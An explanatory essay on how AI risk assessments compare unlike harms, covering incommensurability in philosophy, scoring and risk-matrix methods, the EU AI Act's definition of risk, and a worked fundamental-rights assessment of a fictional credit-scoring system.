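# Comparing Unlike Harms in AI Risk Assessments

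## What assessors compare, and what incommensurable means

Before a company or public agency puts an AI system into use, and often again while the system runs, someone has to work out what harm it could do. Developers, regulators, courts and outside researchers all do some of this work, which is usually called AI risk assessment. They estimate how likely each harm is and how severe, where severity means how bad the harm would be if it occurred. They also have to compare the harms with each other, since nobody can fix everything at once and a change that reduces one harm often makes another worse. When harms differ in kind, as a broken hip and an insult do, there is no obvious basis for comparing them because no natural unit measures both.

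### Five kinds of harm

In an invented example, a city uses software to set the weekly hours of home care for each disabled resident. A nurse fills in a questionnaire, the software turns the answers into a number of hours, and nobody at the city may change the number. One resident, who has multiple sclerosis, drops from 40 hours to 25.

The city gives her no reasons and no chance to object. This is a dignitary harm, a wrong to a person's standing, such as being demeaned, watched or judged without a hearing. It would still be a wrong if she didn't mind, or if 25 hours was the correct figure. Psychological harm is distress or damage to mental health, and she suffers it when she lies awake wondering who will help her out of bed. Economic harm is the loss of money, work or property, and she loses savings by paying for a private carer. Physical harm is injury, illness or death, and she is hurt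 when she falls one evening with nobody in the house.

Group-level harm is harm to a group or to society that a list of what each individual suffers does not fully capture. Suppose the questionnaire records only what residents can do on the day of the visit. The symptoms of multiple sclerosis often come and go, so people who have it lose hours of care more often than other people with the same needs. The city's care system also now gives their illness less weight, which harms them as a group even if a particular member gets the right number of hours.

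These kinds of harm overlap, which matters when assessors count them. The fall leads to bills, which cause worry, so one event involves three kinds of harm. Dignitary and psychological harm are especially easy to confuse, because distress is often the visible sign of an indignity. But a person the city secretly watches is wronged but feels no distress, and a courteous, correct refusal may upset someone without wronging them. Group-level harm consists partly of individual harms, so an assessor who adds it to the individual list counts some of them twice.

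Five categories is also a coarse grouping. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) drew on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to identify nine top-level types of harm with sixty-nine sub-categories. They note that it is hard to separate a technology's primary effects from its secondary and tertiary ones. A finer list helps an assessor notice harms, but the assessor still has to judge how bad each one is compared with the others.

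### No common unit, or no ranking

Two harms are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. They are incomparable when no ranking holds between them, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Incomparability is a much stronger claim, and the philosopher Ruth Chang warns against inferring it from incommensurability. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) points out that things without a common unit may still be ranked in order of priority.

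The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that if the side of a square is 1, its diagonal is the square root of 2, which can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Yet the diagonal is clearly longer than the side. (Later mathematicians put both lengths on the scale of real numbers, which gives them a common measure.) Aristotle applied the idea to values and doubted that money could measure all of them. But he also hinted that a stipulated currency might do for "practical purposes", and much of modern risk assessment relies on that concession.

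Chang distinguishes a weak thesis, that no single unit measures every value, from a strong one, that no unit measures even two given values together. She thinks the weak thesis is enough to make cost–benefit analysis inaccurate as a general way of valuing goods, because such analysis puts lives and safety equipment on a single monetary scale.

The meaning of "incommensurable" varies confusingly between writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to two items when neither is better and they are not equally good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. For an assessor, the narrower sense, that the items lack a common unit of measurement, is more useful because it leaves open whether they can be ranked.

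Things can also only be compared in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. In her example, two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. The resident's fall and her missing hearing are likewise easy to rank by days in hospital or by the cost of putting things right. The dispute is about ranking them by overall severity, and an assessment that substitutes cost of repair without saying so doesn't address that dispute.

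### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some harms can't be ranked against each other starts with an example. Suppose the city denies the resident a hearing and, separately, a payment error costs her $900.

1. The denied hearing is neither worse nor less bad than losing $900.
2. Losing $890 is slightly less bad than losing $900.
3. Losing $890 is still not less bad than the denied hearing. Ten dollars does not settle the matter.
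4. If the denied hearing and the $900 loss were equally bad, anything less bad than the loss would also be less bad than the denied hearing. Step 3 rules that out, so they are not equally bad.

Then none of the three ordinary relations (worse, less bad, equally bad) holds between them. A reader who rejects step 1 at $900 can try another figure. Someone with a firm verdict at every figure has an exchange rate between hearings and money accurate to ten dollars, which few people would admit to having. In Raz's original example, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it the better choice.

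One obvious objection is that one of the two harms is worse, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. Chang (2002) responds in *The Possibility of Parity* with an example. You have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. The example is less persuasive for harms to other people, because assessors don't have the authority over those harms that they have over their own taste. Chang therefore offers a version of the argument that does not depend on verdicts about particular pairs.

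That version assumes that a one-dollar change in salary cannot turn a career from worse than a very different career into better than it. A large enough raise would make the legal career better than the other, and a large enough cut would make it worse, so at some salary in between it must be neither better nor worse. If the two careers were exactly equal at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar change would then turn law from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption, so the two careers are not equal.

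Philosophers who accept the argument this far disagree about what it establishes. Raz concludes that the options are incomparable. Chang objects that this assumes two things can compare only as better, worse or equal. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two items on a par are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom is more creative than the other. She imagines a line of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, and ending with a very bad one. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he is plainly more creative. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each better sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

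Arguments built from many tiny steps are unreliable, since an argument of the same form can "prove" that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Chang maintains that her argument does not depend on vague words in that way. John Broome thinks vagueness explains every hard comparison. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline cases of "redder than". Broome argues that "better than" has borderline cases too. He earlier relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not redder than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not redder than X, then Y is definitely redder than X. He now concedes that the principle has counterexamples, and relies more on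 a practical puzzle.

The city could face the same puzzle. In spring it chooses between its human caseworkers and software that comes with a right of appeal. Neither seems worse, and it keeps the caseworkers. By autumn the vendor has dropped the right of appeal. The comparison is still unclear, but this time the city buys the software. It could have had the same software with a right of appeal, so it has ended up with a definitely worse result through two choices that each looked permissible. If the options really had no ranking, Broome argues, the city may have done nothing wrong at either point. If "worse" is merely vague, then however we make the word precise, one of the two decisions was a mistake, though we normally can't say which. This looks like a better account of what went wrong, and it is the best reason to take the vagueness reading seriously.

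The readings also differ on what a decision-maker may do. On Chang's view, a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, so parity permits a choice and true incomparability blocks it. Others, following the economist Amartya Sen, require only that the chosen option not be worse than any alternative, so a choice between incomparable options can still be justified. An assessor does not need to settle this disagreement. If a method scores one harm at 41 and an unlike harm at 40, nobody can justify that difference, whether the cause is incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance.

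### Valuing in different ways

Some writers object to the comparison itself. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein claims that human values are plural and do not reduce to some larger value, and that people do not assess goods along a single metric. Elizabeth Anderson goes further, holding that there is no truth about a comparison that has no practical function. On her account, to value something is to take up a fitting attitude towards it, and these attitudes differ. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks about what she owes her mother and her friend, and ranking their overall worth would serve no purpose.

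The standard reply is that people trade such goods every day. Chang's example is an emergency-room doctor who could spend 20 hours a day saving lives but works 16 and uses some of the remaining time for good meals. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life. Chang also notes an asymmetry in the cases meant to show incomparability. People who would refuse to sell a friendship would gladly give money to have one. If friendship and money were truly incomparable, they ought to refuse both trades.

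The argument from daily trades is a good reply to Anderson and a weaker one to Sunstein. Such trades show that people somehow rank unlike goods, but not that a common unit lies behind the ranking. The doctor also gives up her own leisure or meals, along with other people's chances, while the city's assessor gives up nothing. When the city accepts a few more denied hearings in return for lower costs, the residents lose and the taxpayers gain. John Rawls's complaint against consequentialism, that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another person's hardship, applies to that trade even if a common unit exists.

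### Two kinds of adding up

There are therefore two sums. The first adds across kinds of harm, combining the resident's fall, fear, lost savings and denied hearing into one figure for her. The second adds across people, combining her figure with those of her neighbours. Incommensurability would be a problem for the first sum even if she were the city's only resident. Adding across people has its own difficulties, which remain even if everyone suffers the same kind of harm.

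Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The first harms people at random, while the second harms only members of a single poor minority. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Expected totals have a similar problem. If person *i* faces a probability *p*ᵢ of one unit of harm, the expected total is *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ. A policy certain to harm one particular person scores 1, and so does a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. One proposed solution is to replace each probability with a weighted one, *w*(*p*ᵢ), before adding. But Beckers and colleagues point out that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them, so the right weighting is not obvious. People also disagree about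 whether very small harms to very many people add up to a large one, a question that live facial recognition raises in practice.

Even the number of people harmed depends on the baseline. For example, a disease may kill half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, while a second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first drug harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once and get 16% for the first drug and 20% for the second. Harm from the care software may likewise mean fewer hours than last year, or fewer than a caseworker would have granted.

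### Scales and rules

Adding severity scores also requires a cardinal scale. Such a scale has a unit, so differences between scores are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only order, so a severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Some cardinal scales, such as length, also have a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. Fahrenheit has a unit but no true zero, so 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F.

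On an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, the choice of labels can decide the total:

- System A scores 4 and 2, system B scores 3 and 3, and both total 6.
- Relabel grades 4 and 5 as 9 and 10, which keeps the order, and A totals 11 against B's 6.

With a cardinal measure such as money, a change of unit leaves the result alone:

- A costs someone €400 and then €200, B costs €300 twice, and both total €600.
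- In cents both total 60,000.

Assessors also choose how to combine the scores. Under a compensatory rule, a good score on one criterion can cancel a bad score on another. Under a threshold rule, a duty or a ban applies once one kind of harm reaches a set level, whatever the other scores. Suppose assessors score the harms of two systems from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. They would prefer the system with the lower average under the compensatory rule, and reject any system with a dignitary score of 8 or more under the threshold rule.

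| System | Dignitary | Economic | Compensatory rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | Average 5, preferred | Stop |
| Q | 6 | 6 | Average 6 | May proceed |

The average treats one point of dignitary harm as equal to one point of economic harm. That is an exchange rate, the amount of one harm that a method treats as equal to a given amount of another, even if nobody chose it deliberately. The threshold rule needs no exchange rate. It resembles what philosophers call discontinuity, where enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Its drawback is that a small difference in score can decide the outcome, since a system at 7.9 passes and one at 8 does not, and someone still has to justify setting the threshold at 8.

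### What the assessment has to produce

How much comparison an assessor needs depends on what the assessment is for. Ranking risks to decide what to fix first requires the most, since every harm must be placed relative to every other. Assigning a risk class that triggers legal duties can require less, because the assessor may be able to check each harm against a threshold without comparing harms with each other. Deciding whether to deploy, change or stop a system requires comparing whole options, including their benefits and what would happen without the system.

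Assessors use several methods to compare unlike harms. A risk matrix is a grid that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a risk rating. A points score adds up the points attached to answers on a questionnaire. Multi-criteria decision analysis scores options on several criteria and combines the scores, usually with weights elicited from experts or the public. Economists express harms in money using willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to avoid a harm or reduce its risk. Severity thresholds set a level of death, injury or loss at which duties begin. Health units express illness and injury as years of healthy life lost. Assessors can also use judgement without a formula. Its most developed legal form is the proportionality test, in which a court asks whether a measure's aim justifies its interference with a right and, as the last step, balances the two.

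## Risk matrices for fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for an AI system according to the risk it poses. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The harm may be to health, safety or fundamental rights, so one definition has to cover both an injury and an unfair trial. The Act has no formula for combining probability with severity, and no unit for the severity of an unfair trial. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the European Commission has not supplied a method for calculating risk either. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

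A risk matrix is an obvious way to fill the gap, because it needs only the two judgements about each harm that the definition mentions, its probability and its severity.

### Duties and dates

The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. High-risk systems include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam marking, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

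The AI Act requires both providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, and some deployers, the organisations that use them, to estimate risk. Providers must identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that judgement itself. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using a system. This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

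None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

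The official form for the Article 27 assessment is also unfinished. The European Commission announced a draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final and notify a market surveillance authority of the results. Until then, an organisation that wants to prepare must choose or invent a method.

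### LoanLens: one score for each right

Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a method called FRIAct and try it on LoanLens, a fictional credit-scoring system. In the example, a bank already has a machine-learning model that gives each loan applicant a score from 1 to 100. The bank adds a generative AI chatbot that lets a loan officer see the score and ask about the applicant's documents. The officer makes the final decision and can override the score by giving a reason.

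The assessor starts with a questionnaire in which each answer carries a risk level from 1 to 10. A few answers halt the assessment, such as an answer that nobody can override the system. The assessor averages the levels within each section and then averages the section scores. LoanLens gets 7.5 for its deployment process, partly because of the generative AI, but only 1.0 for human oversight. The average across its six sections is 3.1.

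The matrix comes next. For each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the system might affect, the assessor gives three scores, again from 1 to 10. Intensity is how bad the worst conceivable outcome would be. Effort of remediation is how hard it would be to put right, and likelihood is how probable a harmful error is. The rest is arithmetic:

- severity = (intensity + effort of remediation) ÷ 2
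- impact = severity × likelihood
- final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × impact

The last formula uses the questionnaire result on a 100-point scale, so 3.1 becomes 31. A right with a final score below 50 passes. From 50 up to 75, the system needs mitigation or monitoring, and at 75 or above it cannot go ahead as planned. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights and thresholds arbitrary.

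They set intensity at 10 for human dignity, because a wrongful refusal can seriously undermine a person's sense of agency and worth. Effort is 2 and likelihood is 1. Severity is therefore 6, impact is 6, and the final score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5. The other rights score similarly.

| Rights | Intensity | Effort | Likelihood | Impact | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of persons with disabilities; access to services of general economic interest | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 13.5 |
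| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 12.8 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.45 |
| Liberty and security; marrying and founding a family | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12.1 |

All nine rights pass easily, mainly because a loan officer reviews the model's score before it affects the applicant. Cosentini and colleagues use this safeguard to justify the low effort and low likelihood for every right, and it also lowers the questionnaire result, so one assumption reduces the final risk score in three places. They offer no evidence on how often loan officers catch a wrong score, which matters a good deal when the scoring model needs to be only 80% accurate.

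The choice of rights also affects the result. The assessment identifies foreigners, women and people with disabilities as groups that a biased model might disadvantage. But the nine rights in the matrix do not include privacy, data protection or non-discrimination, so the model cannot fail on any of these.

It would also be hard for LoanLens to fail on the rights that are included. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of intensity, effort of remediation and likelihood, 887 pass, 110 call for mitigation or monitoring, and 3 stop the system when the questionnaire result is 31. The combinations are not all equally plausible, but one that passes, with a final score of 47.1, has an intensity of 10, which FRIAct labels "catastrophic", a likelihood of 9, which it labels "almost certain", and an effort of 2.

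This happens because averaging intensity with effort is a compensatory rule, meaning that an easy remedy offsets much of a grave harm. That may be sensible for the financial harm of a refused loan, since the bank can reverse its decision. It is less convincing for a dignitary harm, because the bank still judged someone unfairly, even if it later reverses the decision.

After deployment, the assessor adds a measure called robustness, calculated as 10 minus the system's accuracy out of ten. LoanLens is 80% accurate, so its robustness score is 2. The assessor averages this with likelihood, which raises the probability score from 1 to 1.5. Together with a worse questionnaire result, this takes the dignity score to 18.6. (The published table gives an impact of 6.75 for family and professional life, though 5 × 1.5 is 7.5. The right passes either way.) The same step could lower the score of a worse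 system. If harm to dignity were almost certain, with a likelihood of 10, the 80% accuracy would reduce the probability score to 6 and the impact from 60 to 36, even though good overall accuracy doesn't make a nearly certain harm any rarer.

FRIAct never adds the nine final scores together. Each right has to pass on its own, so a good result for property cannot make up for a bad one for dignity. This avoids the most obvious objection to scoring unlike harms, but the rights still share a scale and a set of thresholds. Dignity and the freedom to conduct a business both have an intensity of 10, so the method treats a wrongful refusal as equally grave for each. Cosentini and colleagues explain why each right gets a 10, but they don't explain why the two harms are equally grave.

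### HUDERIA: four variables and no fixed rule

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, takes a looser approach. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance for assessing what AI systems could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For each possible harm, a team considers four variables:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm would be
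- scope, which covers how many people it would affect and for how long
- reversibility, or how far those people could return to their earlier situation
- probability

The first three make up severity. The team also asks which groups would suffer the harm more acutely and which are more exposed to it. People on low incomes, for instance, may be heavily exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. FRIAct has no separate term for the number of people affected, so LoanLens could get the same scores whether it assessed a hundred applicants or a million.

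HUDERIA lets users decide how to combine the variables, whether with a formula, a risk matrix or rules without numbers. The choice can easily change the order of priorities. Suppose a team rates two harms from LoanLens on scales from 1 to 4, where 4 is worst. A wrongful refusal gets 3 for scale, 2 for scope, 3 for reversibility and 2 for probability. Collecting slightly too much data about every applicant gets 1, 4, 2 and 4 on the same variables. The data collection ranks as worse if the team adds the ratings, by 11 to 10, but the refusal ranks as worse if it multiplies them, by 36 to 32.

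The guidance recommends considering both harms that are grave for a few people and harms that are slight for many, but it gives no rule for trading one off against the other. Before the detailed assessment, the team applies a threshold rule that requires no score. If the team concludes that a use of AI is incompatible with respect for human rights, and decides not to build or deploy the system, it can skip the remaining steps.

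Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers EU-funded researchers a method that falls between FRIAct's formula and HUDERIA's open choice. The note is explicitly not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no averaging across rights and no numerical scores that researchers could multiply.

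### What goes wrong when assessors multiply ratings

FRIAct's scores for intensity and likelihood are ordinal, like many ratings of past AI incidents. They rank levels without measuring the distance between them, so multiplying them makes the result depend on the arbitrary choice of a number for each level.

One such choice is whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst grade. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, a harm rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity scores 9. A harm rated 2 and 4 scores 8, so it ranks as less serious. If 1 is worst instead, the first harm's grades are still 3 and 3, and the second's become 4 and 2. The scores are still 9 and 8, but a low score now means high risk, so the second harm ranks as more serious even though the judgments about both harms are unchanged.

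Even when real quantities lie behind the grades, sorting them into categories loses information. Imagine a matrix for financial losses with these bands:

| Grade | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% to 50% | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | €1 million to €10 million |

An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million and a 49% chance of losing €9.9 million fall in the same cell of the matrix, although their expected losses, about €121,000 and €4.85 million, differ fortyfold. This is known as range compression. The matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 51% chance of losing €110,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12 and has an expected loss of about €56,000. A 49% chance of losing €950,000 scores only 3 × 3 = 9, although its expected loss is more than eight times as large.

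The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) studied these errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. He also found that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent harms tend to be mild and grave ones rare.

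A grid with four cells is enough to show how. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. A risk that is low on both is rated "low", and a risk that is high on only one is rated "medium". If the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk, then every low risk has a larger product of likelihood and severity than every medium one. For example, a risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is medium and has a product of 0.09, while a risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low and has a product of 0.14. An assessor who used the ratings to compare a low risk with a medium one would always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would give the right answer about half the time.

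Frequency and severity are probably negatively correlated among the harms from a working AI system. A system that often caused serious harm would probably not stay in use for long, so a list of its harms is likely to contain frequent minor ones and rare serious ones.

Cox's proof is difficult to apply to fundamental rights because it measures a matrix's errors against the product of probability and a numerical severity. Nobody knows the true numerical severity of an insult to dignity, and there may be no such number. This doesn't exempt FRIAct from Cox's criticism, because FRIAct multiplies its scores, which makes sense only if the product is meaningful. Without an independent measure of severity, its errors are no less likely but are harder to detect.

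### Evidence from practice

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk management standards to examine how engineers use matrices. The papers promoted matrices as best practice without discussing alternatives or weighing advantages and disadvantages. Thomas and colleagues showed that the ratings depend on arbitrary design choices, including where the category boundaries fall and whether higher scores mean more or less risk. They concluded that the flaws are inherent in matrices and recommended using methods from decision analysis instead.

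The review shows that a whole industry adopted the tool without much testing. It does not measure how many bad decisions followed, because that would require knowing what the same engineers would have decided without a matrix. It also comes from oil and gas, where money is often a workable measure of severity, while rights assessments lack even that measure.

Matrices are also supposed to help people understand risks, which is easier to test. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested it in *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use* (2022). In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, they compared how well people understood risk information presented as text or in matrices of different designs. The matrices were not always better than text. Comprehension improved when the labels reflected the uneven steps of the underlying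 scale. For example, if each grade is ten times worse than the last, the grades can be labelled 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3. There was weaker evidence that making the cells grow in size improved comprehension.

Participants also preferred reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood, and the design changes did not affect this preference. A method based only on the product of impact and likelihood cannot reflect it.

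### The case for using a matrix anyway

Defenders of matrices value the discussion that the exercise produces and the small amount of data it needs, and mostly don't claim that the numbers are accurate. Cosentini and colleagues, for example, scored LoanLens before deployment, when a bank would have no record of its errors in use. To fill in the grid, they had to ask how a refused loan could affect an elderly person or someone planning a family. They also had to write down why liberty got a 6 and dignity a 10, which lets readers see exactly where they disagree.

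The alternatives to risk matrices are also worse than critics sometimes suggest. Decision analysis needs probabilities, which may be guesses too when the system is new. An organisation without the budget for a full study may either use a matrix or do no assessment.

I think this defence works for the rows of the matrix and fails for the final score. 

Listing the rights, asking who would suffer and recording reasons are all useful and don't require multiplication. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, a milder conclusion than that of Thomas and colleagues.

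### Three readings of "combination"

The Act's definition of risk doesn't require multiplication either. Gil Gasiola and colleagues set out several ways to read the word "combination" in it and show that which systems count as high-risk depends on the reading.

Under the expected-risk reading, an assessor multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

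Here *P*(*E*) is the probability of event *E* and *s*(*E*) is its severity. The weakness is that an extreme harm with a very small probability can come out as minimal risk.

In a balancing analysis, the assessor considers the expected risk, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The assessor then chooses the lightest risk class that keeps the balanced risk acceptable.

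On a severity-first reading, the assessor sets a severity threshold and estimates probability only for the systems above it. Starting with probability would select a different set of systems.

An invented example with three systems shows how much the readings can differ. Severity runs from 0 to 100. Under the expected-risk reading, a system is high-risk if its expected risk is 10 or more. For simplicity, the balancing column assumes that the three systems are equally beneficial, that regulation would halve the expected risk, and that the cost of regulation is equivalent to 8 points. The severity-first rule requires a severity of at least 50 and then a probability of at least 0.5%.

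| System | Severity | Probability | Expected risk | Balancing | Severity-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1% | 0.9, not high | Saves 0.45, not high | High |
| B | 30 | 60% | 18, high | Saves 9, high | Not high |
| C | 70 | 20% | 14, high | Saves 7, not high | High |

No two rules agree on all three systems. The severity-first rule also breaks one of Cox's conditions for a good matrix, that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. If the lowest likelihood band extends to zero, no risk in that band can receive the top rating under this condition, however severe the harm. Anyone who believes that some harms to rights require attention at almost any probability must therefore reject expected risk as the standard, along with the part of Cox's case against matrices that depends on it.

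Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act itself combines balancing with a severity-first approach. It bans some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects, and a particular system can then be excluded from the high-risk class if it is unlikely to cause harm. A system's purpose can also change the result, which suggests balancing. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but permits it for medical or safety reasons.

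This is one plausible reading of the text. Legislators might instead ban a practice because they think its use is nearly certain to cause harm, and such a ban would be just as consistent with expected risk. It is unclear from the Act which calculation, if any, its drafters had in mind.

The choice of reading could matter for LoanLens even though the system is already high-risk. FRIAct gives five of the nine rights an intensity of 10, but a likelihood of 1 reduces their scores to 13.5. A severity-first assessor who measured severity by intensity would pick out those five rights before considering likelihood. The bank might still launch the system, but it would first have to produce evidence that loan officers catch wrongful refusals.

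### Risk hacking

If companies are allowed to choose the risk assessment method, they can pick one that gives a convenient answer. Gil Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A company could then put its system in too low a risk class and have fewer duties than it should.

Providers have plenty of discretion in how they estimate probability. Suppose a provider tests a system 100 times and sees no harm. A frequentist who uses the observed rate puts the probability at zero, which makes the expected risk zero however severe the harm. A Bayesian who starts with every probability equally plausible gets about 1%. A cautious assessor might use the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 3%. Had the provider run only 10 tests and seen no harm, the observed rate would still be zero, but the Bayesian figure would be about 8% and the cautious one about 26%. Using the observed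 rate therefore encourages providers to test less, while the other two methods encourage more testing. Providers can also choose the unit of probability, such as one conversation or a year of use, and this may change the result even more.

Assessors have similar discretion when they rate severity and combine it with probability. In FRIAct, an assessor can omit a right, call an error rare or adjust the arbitrary 30/70 weights. Cosentini and colleagues' example shows that it could be hard to tell a sincere assessor from a cynical one by the form they fill in, though there's no reason to suspect gaming in the example itself, since the bank it assesses is fictional.

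The concern about risk hacking so far rests on companies' incentives. Gil Gasiola and colleagues document no company that has done it, and the high-risk duties have not started. But the incentive is strong where Article 6(3) lets a company judge whether its own system is high-risk. As a partial remedy, Gil Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would expose a result that depends on one favourable interpretation, though someone would still have to decide what to do when the estimates disagree.

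### Whether to score rights at all

Some legal scholars object to using risk matrices for fundamental rights at all. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, for example, understand these rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On this view, people who try to measure a right's value misunderstand its purpose. If a bank's software violates an applicant's dignity, the treatment is unacceptable even if it was unlikely or is cheap to remedy.

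EU law supports part of this objection. Most Charter rights can be limited, but a measure that compromises the essence of a right is invalid whatever its benefits. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a decision on personal data transfers to the United States on that ground, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. Cosentini and colleagues regard human dignity as an absolute right. Yet under their formula, a maximum harm to dignity can score only 13.5 out of 100 if it is unlikely and easy to remedy, and the formula would let a catastrophic and almost certain harm to dignity pass.

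Gil Gasiola and colleagues reply that law already measures interferences with rights. Courts must judge how serious an interference is when applying the proportionality test. They also award money for violations, as in *Bindl v Commission*, where an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred. Unless the law treats every AI system alike, someone must decide which ones interfere with rights more seriously. Gasiola and colleagues accept that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose.

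The reply refutes the claim that nobody can compare interferences at all, since a court that finds one form of surveillance more serious than another has ranked them and given its reasons. But the award in *Bindl* compensates for a past wrong. It doesn't mean that the Commission may transfer people's data unlawfully for €400 each, or that €800 would be the right sum for a wrong twice as bad.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues also suggest that an order of preferences rests on underlying numerical values, which they say much of economics assumes. But economists need only the order to represent ordinary choices, and any set of numbers that keeps the order will do. The order alone therefore can't determine which numbers to multiply. A ranking of interferences can support levels of severity for each right and a threshold above which a system may not proceed, but not FRIAct's product of severity and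 likelihood.

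## Ranking kinds of harm from AI incident records

Assessors who score a system before launch, as in the LoanLens example, have to guess at its harms. Records of past incidents seem to be firmer evidence. An assessor could use them to find out which kinds of harm have been worst and work on those first. Two recent studies try to rank kinds of harm from such records. The newer one contains two rankings that are almost exact opposites.

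### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, about harm in which AI played a part. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications and severity ratings to these reports. It now covers about 1,600 incidents, according to *How is AI harming us?* by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the 1,498 incidents in an export dated 10 June 2026.

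Each incident in the export has ratings for ten kinds of harm. Every kind gets three ratings, one for each "pathway". The direct rating covers immediate harm, the indirect rating covers secondary harm, and the inferred rating covers harm that the rater infers from the description. That makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 altogether.

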